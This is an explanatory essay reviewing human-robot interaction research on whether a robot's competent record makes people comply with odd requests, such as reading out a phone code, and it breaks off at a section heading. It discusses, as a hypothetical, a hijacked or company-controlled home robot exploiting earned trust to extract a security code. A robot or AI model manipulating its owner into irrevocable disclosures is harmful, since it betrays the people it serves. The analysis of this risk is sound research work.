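# Do people comply more with a robot that has proved competent, and how can that trust be exploited?

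## Trust, compliance and how experiments test them

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots deal with one another. Much of the research is about what makes people trust a robot and when they shouldn't. A narrower question is what people will do when a robot asks them to, and whether a robot that does its job well gains influence over matters unrelated to that job.

Suppose a household robot has folded the laundry and loaded the dishwasher every evening for six weeks without breaking anything. One evening it asks its owner to read aloud the six-digit code that has just arrived on her phone. This request is odd, meaning that it lies outside the robot's normal job and the owner sees no clear reason for it. It is also irrevocable, because she cannot take the code back once she has read it out. A request to move a chair into the hall would be revocable, because she could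 move the chair back. Do the six weeks of competent work make her more likely to read out the code? If so, could someone have arranged them for that purpose?

### Home robots in late 2026

The case is only slightly ahead of the current market. The ordinary home robot is still a vacuum cleaner. *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026) describes five Roombas, the most expensive of which maps rooms by laser, avoids obstacles with the help of cameras, and mops. Some of the rival models in *The U.S. Just Banned Some Robot Vacuums* (Jancer, 2026) even have a robot arm. Machines like these seldom prompt their owners to do anything beyond emptying a bin or freeing a wheel.

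Robots that can hold a conversation cost far more, and people order them well before delivery. The most prominent is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. The company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries in 2026. According to the announcement, NEO folds laundry, tidies shelves, fetches things and opens the door to guests. It converses using a built-in large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It remembers earlier conversations and can suggest a dish based on ingredients its cameras recognise on a kitchen counter. Production has since begun in Hayward, California, and 1X aims to deliver to the first private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid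 Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", but reported that 1X employees were already using discarded NEO heads without bodies, one of which chose a film and started it on the television when somebody asked.

Isaac 1, from Weave Robotics, is cheaper and rolls on wheels. Weave opened preorders in July 2026 at $7,999, or $449 a month, and promised deliveries in California for the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. According to The Gadgeteer, the robot has two routines. It does the laundry, from finding the dirty clothes to putting the clean ones away, and it tidies beds, toys, shoes and clutter every day. Elon Musk now aims to deliver Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to customers in late 2027 and cites trouble with the hands, durability and AI, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says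 hands still a problem*.

When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's NEO in 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body using a virtual-reality headset. The first buyers have to accept that these employees will see them and their homes, according to a Russian magazine article, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The article says that 1X protects owners by letting the operator connect only with their permission and at the agreed time, and that a glowing ring on the robot's head shows when a session is under way. Owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere in the world with an app and a headset, according to the order page, 1X's *NEO*. Weave's staff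 can also look through Isaac 1's cameras and help when its AI gets stuck. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) objected that a robot is not ready to ship unless it can work autonomously and keep what it sees inside the home.

A robot that talks, remembers and suggests a dinner already prompts its owner to do things, although the makers advertise their machines only as taking requests. It could ask for a code without any extra equipment. Because people at the company can control the robot's body, an owner's beliefs about the robot are partly beliefs about those people.

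### Trust, compliance and reliance

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Many researchers start from this definition. Both conditions matter, because an owner who watches the robot's every movement, or who would lose nothing if it failed, has no need to trust it.

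Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly as they can an act of compliance. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) takes compliance to mean doing something because someone else has asked, while free to refuse. The owner who reads out the code is complying. She may do so because she trusts the robot, but she may also be polite, curious or in a hurry.

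Some researchers treat compliance as a visible sign of trust, and one experiment described by Boos and colleagues partly supports this. A robot advised people which of two charities to give money to, and those who held more trusting beliefs about the robot followed its advice more. But following the advice did not predict whether they wanted to use the robot again, probably because they had no reason to prefer either charity and so lost nothing by going along with it. Compliance of that sort is weak evidence of trust and a poor basis for predicting what the same people would do with a security code.

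Reliance is different again, and involves no request at all. A person relies on a robot when she lets it do a task, or uses its help, without checking. The owner who no longer looks to see whether the glasses are in the dishwasher the right way up relies on the robot. (Research on warning systems, from which both terms came into robotics, has a narrower usage: an operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds and relies by doing nothing while it is silent.)

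Whether a person trusts a robot too much depends on the robot. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, separate trust, which is a state of the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot, and point out that neither directly determines the other. A mismatch between them is either undertrust or overtrust. Overtrust means trusting or using a robot beyond what its abilities or intentions justify. Calibrated trust matches what the robot can and will do. The "justified trust" that Mazzola and colleagues recommend is similar, but also requires the robot to give people enough information to understand its behaviour. They also expect first-hand experience to help bring trust into line with the robot's real capacities. That is plausible for the capacities the experience covers, as when someone judges how well a robot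 does laundry after six weeks of having it do theirs.

### Competence and intent

It is much less clear what the owner can infer about the phone code from the six weeks. The usual account of what trust rests on comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) names three grounds on which one person finds another trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is good will towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, including honesty. A highly skilled accountant may still lack benevolence and integrity.

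For robots, the important distinction is between trust in competence and trust in intent. Trust in competence is the belief that the robot can do the task. Trust in intent is the belief that the robot, and whoever directs it, means well and is honest. Roboticists make a similar distinction. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025), a review of studies with older adults, reports a division between performance-based trust, which concerns the robot's reliability and capability at a given task, and relation-based trust, which is the acceptance of the robot as a trusted social agent. Relation-based trust is not the same as trust in intent, because a person can accept a robot as company without having considered whether its maker is honest.

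Philosophers have often said that people merely rely on objects, which raises doubt about whether a robot can sensibly be said to have intent. Someone is disappointed when a ladder breaks but feels betrayed when a friend lets her down. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, cites evidence that people do trust social robots, and explains why this is troubling. Friendly behaviour in a person is fallible but fairly good evidence of a cooperative attitude. In a robot it is no such evidence, because designers copied the behaviour and there is no attitude behind it. Trusting a robot because it is friendly would therefore be a mistake. Sweeney thinks people mostly avoid this mistake because they know at some level that the robot's character is a fiction in which they take part, and they can check their trust against a separate judgement of how reliable the product is.

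This remedy works well enough for the dishwasher but less well for the code, since a perfectly reliable product may still serve someone who means harm. The intent that matters there is that of the company, the employee in the headset, or an intruder who has gained control. A robot controlled by a thief would fold shirts as neatly as one under honest control for as long as the thief chose to wait, so the owner cannot tell from the shirts which one she has. The shirts may still be slight evidence, because a firm that takes care over its laundry software perhaps takes care over its security as well. But that is a guess about the firm, and a much weaker inference than expecting a robot that has done the laundry well to keep doing it well.

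Researchers call it trust transfer when a person extends trust earned in one kind of task to another kind of task or request. Trusting a robot to make beds because it folds shirts well is mostly harmless. But if people also trust its intentions because it has proved competent, that would open the way to social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving up information, access or money.

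### The usual experiment

Experiments that test whether people make this transfer generally have three steps. First, a participant watches or works with a robot that either does its job well or makes mistakes, with researchers choosing at random which robot each participant meets. The robot then makes a request, and the researchers record whether the participant complies. The request may be part of the job, as when the robot recommends an answer in a shared task. It may also be odd, as in an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire where a robot asked visitors to a house to pour orange juice into a potted plant.

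Counting the people who comply is not enough, because some would have done the same thing unasked. Boos and colleagues therefore compare behaviour with a baseline. They borrow a formula from research on a reminder system for clinicians:

P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S)

Here A is the action, N means the action is necessary, and S means the warning system is in use. The formula indicates compliance if people are more likely to take a necessary action with the system than without it. If they are less likely to, it indicates reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened. The same reasoning applies when a robot's request replaces the warning.

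This comparison shows whether the robot has influence. It does not show whether the robot's record gave it that influence, and for that the researchers need a second difference:

P(comply | good record) − P(comply | faulty record)

Trust and compliance are easy to confuse. If nine in ten people do what a robot asks after it has served them flawlessly, and nine in ten also do so after it has made repeated mistakes, the robot has a lot of influence, but none of it comes from its competence.

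Boos and colleagues add that a person has complied or refused only if she noticed the request and understood it. A participant who missed what the robot said will look like someone who refused. The risk of confusing the two is greatest when researchers make the robot seem incompetent by garbling its speech, because this may lower compliance by making the request hard to understand rather than by reducing trust.

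Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, in which participants rate, for instance, how reliable or honest the robot seemed. Gul and colleagues found that the studies of older adults relied largely on such self-reports and on interviews, that most took place in laboratories, and that many participants were healthy people without age-related disabilities. These conditions differ greatly from those of a frail person alone at home with a robot. Researchers also measure behaviour, which shows what participants do rather than what they predict they would do. But behaviour does not reveal participants' reasons, and Boos and colleagues argue that researchers must interview people to learn them. Gul and colleagues want studies to combine subjective and objective measures. Participants may also do what they think the experiment requires of them, which is called a demand effect.

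Many of these experiments are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears autonomous, choosing its words or steering its movements from another room. The method lets researchers study robots that nobody can yet build and stage the same mistake at the same moment for every participant. The setup is less artificial than it may seem, because a 1X employee can also operate a NEO remotely, although the NEO's owner knows about the employee and has booked the session.

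Researchers disagree about why people comply with robots. Some think that people who have seen a robot succeed will do more of what it asks, even when the request has nothing to do with its work. Others think that people comply because of something else in the situation, whatever the robot's record. A third view is that people decide mainly by what the robot asks them to do and how bad the consequences would be if they were wrong, and less by the robot's record.

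## The view that good performance earns compliance

On this view, people treat a robot's past work as evidence of what it will do next. Each success raises their opinion of the robot and makes them more willing to leave it unchecked, take its advice and follow where it leads. Much of this is sensible. Few owners can inspect a robot's software, so its record is usually the best information they have, and checking a flawless machine as often as a clumsy one would waste the time it was supposed to save. To explain why people comply with odd requests, the view also requires that trust be a single attitude towards the robot rather than a separate opinion about each of its jobs. If so, six weeks of doing the laundry well should also make an owner more willing to read out the code on her phone when the robot asks.

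Many studies have found that good performance raises trust in a robot, but only a few have found that it changes whether people check the robot or follow its guidance and advice. None of the experiments that best support the view included an odd request, so applying it to the phone code is an extrapolation.

### From performance to trust

The best-known evidence that a robot's performance affects trust is *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which pooled the results of earlier studies. It collected 29 studies, of which 10 were usable for correlations and 11 for experimental effects, and compared features of the robot, the person and the surroundings. The robot's performance, which includes its reliability and false alarm rate, had the strongest association with trust (r = 0.34, from five studies). Its other attributes,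 such as its personality or how human it seemed, had almost none (r = 0.03). In experiments, better performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by the usual convention.

The correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust, and the figure of 0.71 comes from two experiments. Nearly all the studies also measured trust by asking people about it once, after they had dealt with the robot, so the results don't show whether people behaved any differently.

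Later reviews broadly agree that the robot's features are important. The 2011 work found little evidence that features of the person affect trust. Its update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found that they do, along with features of the robot and the context. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the update still found that robot-related factors have more impact than human ones, such as satisfaction with the interaction. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, grouped experiments by how they made people vulnerable. Experiments on the robot's performance were the most likely to raise trust, although the evidence that the kind of vulnerability matters was mixed.

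Trust also changes as people watch a robot work. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared objects such as a water bottle and a wine glass from a table, and participants could intervene or let it continue. Their trust rose gradually as they let the robot work and saw it succeed, and fell when it failed.

### Four weeks with a cat-feeding robot

Most experiments last an hour or two, but a robot's owner has weeks to form an opinion of it. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) simulated a longer acquaintance by asking 110 people, mainly students or people with an academic background, to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving a beloved cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day the participants chose between a trip into the jungle and a drive to another village, from which they could check on the robot by phone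 and call for help if it had not fed the cat. Those who chose the jungle watched a video with pictures and interesting facts, while those who chose to check watched a tedious car journey and learned whether the cat had eaten.

The robot fed the cat without fail for three weeks, then missed three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so it died if the participant spent those days on safari.

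| | Trust rating (0–10) | Check calls that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4 (three failures) | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Trust rose fastest in the first week, and participants checked less as it continued to rise. By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58.2%) had died. If every participant had called on a random third of the days, roughly the rate in week three, only 30% to 45% of the cats would have died, depending on whether a call on the third day of the failure still came in time. The higher toll suggests that some participants kept calling often while many others had almost stopped, a difference the average number of calls doesn't show.

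Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people learned about the robot before the trip. Each participant saw a video of it preparing food either properly or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The video had a large effect at first, with trust starting at 6.5 after a good demonstration and 3.5 after a bad one. After a week of faultless feeding, the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points. The reviews made a difference of 0.6 points at the start and none a week later.

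Neither the reviews nor the demonstration significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died, but this doesn't show that they had no effect. The effect of reviews on checking narrowly missed significance. After a good demonstration 64% of the cats died, compared with 52% after a bad one, and a study of this size could easily fail to confirm a difference that large. Still, after three weeks of their own experience, people who had started with very different impressions had much the same level of trust. The effect of a warning in a home robot's manual may fade in the same way.

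No group of participants had a robot that failed early on, so the study cannot compare a good record with a faulty one. This weakness matters more here than the imaginary cat. People may have called less in week three partly because they were tired of watching the car journey. Growing trust is the more natural explanation, since the ratings rose over the same weeks, but the design cannot separate it from boredom. Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but they were predicting how they would treat a real pet, and losing the imaginary one had no real consequences for them.

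### Trust as a running estimate

The ratings in the cat study rise quickly, level off and then collapse. A simple model explains why they might do so. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust after each task with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. Two numbers define it. One, α, is the accumulated weight of evidence in the robot's favour, and the other, β, is the weight against it. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

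trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, wₛ, to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount, w_f, to β. Each new event therefore changes trust less as evidence accumulates, so trust stabilizes. For most people w_f is larger than wₛ, so a failure counts for more than a success.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones, which looked for threats and sometimes made mistakes. The participants rated their trust after every trial. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than the errors of two earlier models. The model described some people better than others. Guo and Yang call the people who updated their trust roughly as the model describes "Bayesian decision makers", and they also identified "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

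The cat study gives a worked example, if its ratings are divided by ten. Trust began at 0.5, so α and β start out equal, and both can be set to 1. After n successes and no failures, the model predicts:

trust = (1 + n·wₛ) / (2 + n·wₛ)

For trust to reach 0.72 after seven successes, wₛ must be about 0.22. The model then predicts 0.81 after 14 successes and 0.85 after 21. The actual ratings were equivalent to 0.75 and 0.78, so they rose more slowly than the model predicts.

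Part of the gap may come from counting successes that participants didn't know about. Participants only learned whether the cat had eaten on days when they called, about eight times on average over three weeks. Counting only those feedings lowers the predictions to about 0.79 and 0.83, which are still too high. A more basic difficulty is that ratings are not probabilities. A participant who rates a robot 7.8 out of 10 does not mean that it has a 78% chance of feeding the cat tomorrow. If she did, she would expect it to miss a meal about every four or five days, too often for her to safely spend most of the week in the jungle.

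The same caution applies to the collapse in trust in week four. For trust to fall to 0.34 after three failures, each failure would have to count as much as about 18 successes in the model. Much of that weight probably reflects anger or distress about the cat, since the model includes the number of failures but not their severity.

Three weeks without a failure justified only limited trust in the robot. If it fails each day independently with probability p, the chance of 21 days without a failure is (1 − p)²¹, which is 5% when p is about 0.13. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore consistent with a daily failure rate of up to about 13%, or nearly one missed feeding a week. A participant who had seen only eight feedings could not rule out a rate of 31%, and the laundry robot's owner, after 42 evenings without a failure, could not rule out a rate of about 7%. These figures assume that the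 task stays the same, so they set no limit on how badly the robot might handle a new kind of request.

Guo and Yang's model has a further consequence for overtrust. If a robot succeeds a fraction r of the time, trust eventually settles at:

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

When failures and successes have equal weight, this equals r, so trust matches reliability. If a failure weighs two and a half times as much as a success, trust in a robot that works 90% of the time is only 0.78. But if people never see a failure, their trust approaches 1 whatever the weights. People who weigh failures heavily can therefore trust a robot too little when they see it fail and too much when its failures are rare or hidden.

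### Following guidance and advice

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, compared a guide robot that performed well with one that performed badly, which the cat study did not do. They recruited people online to find the way out of a virtual maze that looked like an office building. Each participant completed two rounds, in different mazes, and chose before each whether to use the robot. In the first round, the robot led some people straight to the exit and others on a long detour or to a corner with no exit, where it stopped. The researchers then looked at whether those who had used the robot chose it again.

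The experiment had two versions. In one, 106 people played for a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to escape an emergency and were told to act as they would in a real one.

In the money version, 25 of the 30 people with an efficient guide (83%) chose it again, as did 42 of the 60 with a bad one (70%). The difference was not significant, even though far fewer people said they trusted the bad guide. Some who used the bad guide again were curious, some thought it would do better this time, and some thought a poor guide was better than none. The guide's earlier performance made a large difference in the emergency version, where 29 of the 30 people whose guide had been efficient used it again, compared with about half of the 60 whose guide had failed.

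This is the clearest evidence that a robot's record changes what people do. Robinette and colleagues concluded that small sums of money are a poor way to make participants feel at risk, and that people rely on the record when they take the danger seriously. That would support the view, because the phone code also puts something at stake. But nobody in the virtual building could get hurt, and when Robinette's team later filled a real building with smoke, people followed even a robot that had just guided them badly. The robot in the maze was also offering to do the same job people had already judged it on. Robinette and colleagues say that they did not examine odd instructions, and that their results disagree with studies that did.

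A newer experiment, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), studied advice given in conversation. Fifty men talked face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The sessions lasted about two and a half hours, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Each man had two error-free interactions with the robot and then a faulty one. In each, they chatted for four minutes about a topic such as travel or music and then made some decisions together. For example, the man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking.

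In the faulty interaction, Pepper interrupted the man, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices. The men's trust in Pepper fell, and its influence on their decisions dropped from a score of 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

The faulty interaction always came last, so tiredness or boredom with the tasks could have caused some of the drop. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses with the order varied gave "small, directionally consistent support" for their overall pattern. A related four-day experiment in Topoglu's 2026 dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, suggests that order matters. People who started with the faulty robot reported more rapport with the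 reliable one when they switched to it.

Pepper's illogical arguments were also part of its advice, so someone who rejected a bad argument for taking an item to a desert island may have been judging the argument and not the robot. Varying the order would not solve this problem. To test the effect of a robot's record alone, an experiment would need a robot that had made mistakes and one that had not to give the same advice in the same words.

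### From one task to another

A study with a robot dog comes closer to testing the step the view needs to explain compliance with odd requests. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students each work with the dog on two unrelated tasks. In the first, the student and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes with symbols that would decipher a code. The dog found useful cubes for half of the students, and mostly useless ones or none for the other half. The researchers also varied how attentive the dog was. An attentive dog followed the student around, hopped when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the student did not. An inattentive one kept its distance and did not respond to the student.

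The students then solved nine visual puzzles by picking the shape that completed a pattern. Before each answer, the dog walked to the option it recommended. It was right about the first three, which were easy, and wrong about five of the remaining six. The students knew that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. The study measured how often they gave the same wrong answer as the dog.

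Competence at searching did not, on average, significantly increase how often students followed the dog's wrong advice on the puzzles. Students followed the dog about equally often if it had been competent, attentive to them, or both, and less often if it had been neither. The evidence for this pattern is modest (p = 0.035 for the interaction between competence and attentiveness, and p = 0.05 for the effect of attentiveness when the dog was incompetent).

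So there is some sign of trust transfer, but a good record was only one way to produce it. Attentiveness also worked, and some students explained why in interviews. One said of a dog that had searched badly, "it made me feel that I could count on it".

That seems to contradict *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Pepper's errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The kind of error may explain the difference. The dog failed at searching but behaved considerately towards its partner. Pepper's errors were themselves inconsiderate, since it interrupted people and made remarks unrelated to what they had said, and nodding and eye contact could hardly make up for that.

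The dog study offers only limited support for the view in the case of the phone code. The students lost nothing by choosing a wrong shape, and both tasks required the dog to be clever, so a student could reasonably take success at one as a hint of ability at the other. Reading out a code requires trust in the robot's intent. Manor and colleagues did not measure that, but they did measure affective trust, the feeling that the robot is supportive and caring. Attentiveness raised affective trust, but competence had no significant effect on it.

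## The view that people comply whatever the robot's record

In the robot dog experiment, students followed a dog that had paid attention to them about as often when it had searched badly as when it had searched well. A second view holds that this is normal. A robot's record changes what people think of it, but whether they do what it asks depends on who they think programmed it, whether it seems to be in charge, whether they owe it a favour, and what they have already agreed to. If that is right, the owner of the laundry robot might read out her phone code on the first evening as readily as after six weeks.

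Two experiments, one in a house in Hertfordshire and the other in a corridor full of artificial smoke at Georgia Tech, support this view. Both compared a robot that performed well with one that performed badly.

### Lunch at a friend's house

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether a home robot's mistakes would make people less willing to follow its unusual requests. Each of their 40 participants, aged 19 to 60, arrived alone at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, supposedly to make lunch with a friend and eat it together. The friend was still out, so the participant had to deal with the friend's robot, Sunflower.

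The robot first showed how well it worked. In its correct mode, it did what the participant selected and drove smoothly to its destination. In its faulty mode, it got a selection wrong and occasionally set off in the wrong direction. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015) lists the four requests it then made, which were the same in both modes. The robot asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and look up a recipe. It then gave the participant the password to log in to the friend's account.

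Participants who met the faulty robot rated it less reliable, competent, trustworthy, helpful and effective than the other group rated theirs, according to a summary in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017). Yet they complied with its requests about as often as the other group. Salem and colleagues concluded that the robot's performance did not substantially influence compliance, although an experiment with only 40 people could have missed a moderate difference.

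The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports overall compliance of 89.4%. It describes this as a share of the participants, but no whole number of people out of 40 gives that percentage. The figure matches 143 of 160 decisions, with 40 people facing four requests each. 27 of the 40 (68%) complied with the request involving the orange juice and the plant, which accounts for 13 of the 17 refusals. That leaves compliance in 116 of 120 decisions (97%) about the letters, the laptop and the password.

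People almost never water a friend's plants with orange juice unasked, so the robot's influence accounts for nearly all of the 68%. Any effect of the robot's record was too small to detect. Salem had expected the opposite, saying in the press release that she "was convinced that common sense would prevail."

Whether participants could undo what the robot asked them to do did make a significant difference. As Kannan, Yu and colleagues summarise the result in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, participants were less willing to cooperate when the effects were irrevocable or possibly harmful. The orange juice is the clearest case, because it stays in the soil, whereas a participant can take letters back out of a bin or close a laptop. But pouring the juice is also the least sensible of the four requests and the only one that might kill a plant, while looking up a recipe before lunch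 is sensible. The requests differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the reluctance came from irrevocability alone.

The password request looks most similar to the phone code request, but there the robot gave the participant a password, whereas the owner of the laundry robot would be giving it a code. Any harm would also have been to the friend, who owned the letters, plant and account. People may be less careful with a friend's privacy than with their own bank account, particularly when the friend's own robot seems to be giving permission.

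Kannan and colleagues, students at Carnegie Mellon University, tried a simpler version. Their robot, Fetch, brought participants a bottle of soap, a bottle of water and an apple, then pointed to where each should go. It did this correctly, wrongly, or wrongly at first and correctly at the end. Participants obeyed the correct and the faulty robot about equally often. But with a faultier robot they hesitated more and looked to the experimenters for confirmation, especially before throwing a full bottle of soap in the bin. The groups were very small, and the faulty robot also gave sillier instructions, so the effect of its record can't be separated from the effect of its requests. Still, the hesitation is useful to know about, because it would not show up in a count of who complied in the end.

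One could object that Sunflower's faults were too mild to put anyone off, since nobody at the Robot House lost anything when it drove the wrong way. A later Hertfordshire study, *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, used an interactive storyboard in which a domestic robot made small or big errors, and linked bigger errors to a bigger loss of trust. Fewer people might have complied with the orange juice request if Sunflower had just made a more serious error.

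### Smoke in the corridor

A mild fault would matter more if the robot's next instruction concerned what it had just got wrong, and if a mistake could be dangerous. Robinette's team first tested this in a virtual building, where about half of the people whose guide had failed them refused to use it again in an emergency. They then repeated the test with a physical robot and artificial smoke in real corridors, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

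The volunteers, mostly students, thought they were there to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and that a hidden researcher controlled it. The main experiment had 26 participants. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, show that the robot guided 13 of them efficiently and the other 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

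While the participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in through was in another direction and had exit signs over it.

All 26 followed the robot. People leaving a building in an emergency tend to use the door they came in by, as Wagner notes in the slides, so most would probably have gone the other way without the robot. The robot therefore had a lot of influence, and its record made no difference. Since only 13 people had a bad guide, the true rate of following such a guide could still be about 80%, but luck is unlikely to explain the contrast with the virtual building. If each of the 13 had been as likely to refuse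 as to follow, the chance of them all following would have been about one in 8,000.

Robinette's team then made the robot perform worse in three follow-up conditions with 16 more people. Five had a "broken" robot, five had an "immobilized" one, and six had one that gave incorrect guidance during the emergency by pointing to a dark room with no visible exit. Some of the 16 saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say that it had broken down.

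Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more, and three left through the marked exit. The first 26 all followed, so the two who waited and the three who left were in the follow-ups, along with 11 who followed. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not go back the way they had come. Georgia Tech adds that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. So some participants did react to mistakes, but they reacted to an instruction that looked wrong at the time, not to the robot's errors a few minutes earlier.

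This is a harder case for the first view than the orange juice. An owner might reasonably think that driving in the wrong direction has little to do with whether letters belong in the bin, but a guide that has just got lost has failed at the job it is now offering to do, so its record should change what people do here if it does anywhere.

It is less certain that the participants chose the robot over the exit sign. Wagner reports that few of them noticed the sign and that they focused on the robot, which was bright, close and waving its arms. Those who missed the sign weren't choosing between the two. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, though they said they trusted the robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from Wagner's group, lists other things the experiment left open, including what people already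 thought of automation, the reason for the emergency and how human the robot looked.

What a robot says at the moment of the request can also outweigh what it did before. In another series of virtual evacuations, a robot that had taken people on a detour tried to win them back by apologising, promising to do better or giving a reason, such as that its exit was closer. According to a chart in Wagner's slides, about 23% of people trusted the robot if the message came soon after the mistake, and about 70% if it came after the same mistake but when they had to choose an exit. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, likewise found that people in a simulated emergency were more inclined to follow a robot that explained itself, in a test where the crowd was going a different way.

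### Faith in the programmers

Participants' own explanations may show why people follow a robot they have just rated as unreliable. Salem and colleagues asked their 40 participants to explain their decisions in writing and sorted the answers into categories that could overlap. Twenty-six people (65%) said that they had simply taken orders or followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". One of them had thought a request odd but had not questioned it. Eight participants mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and six expressed regret.

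The word "autopilot" describes what these people did better than it explains why they did it. One participant gave more of a reason, saying "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately". Wagner similarly concluded from the fire alarm experiment that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes.

The participant's remark suggests that these people did have some trust, but the robot had not earned it. The participant trusted the people behind the robot before it had done anything. This would explain why the faults had so little effect. A robot that sets off in the wrong direction gives a visitor reason to doubt its steering, but not to think that its programmers want to ruin a plant. The faults lowered trust in the robot's competence, but compliance may have depended on trust in the programmers' intentions, and the robot's driving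 was hardly evidence of those.

People do seem to give robots some trust in advance. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, participants picked bricks of different values. The experimenter told them at the start of each session that a new program controlled the robot, so they had no record to go on for the first move. They could see a brick of the highest possible value, but when the robot pointed to another brick, hidden from their view, about 30% took the hidden one. The researchers suggest that these people trusted the robot too much, or perhaps wanted to be kind to it. The other 70% or so took the brick they could see, showing much more caution than anyone did with the friend's laptop.

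Part of the difference may come from who people think is making the request. Some participants in Hertfordshire regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, and Salem and Dautenhahn (2015), in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, point out that people may feel safe because they know that an established university has approved the study. At home, an owner might read out the phone code because she assumes that the manufacturer would never let its robot ask for anything improper. If so, news that somebody had broken into the company's servers should make her much more careful, while a badly folded shirt should make no difference. Neither the Hertfordshire nor the Georgia Tech experiment varied what people believed about whoever was behind the robot, so this explanation still rests mainly on participants' own accounts.

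### Deference to authority

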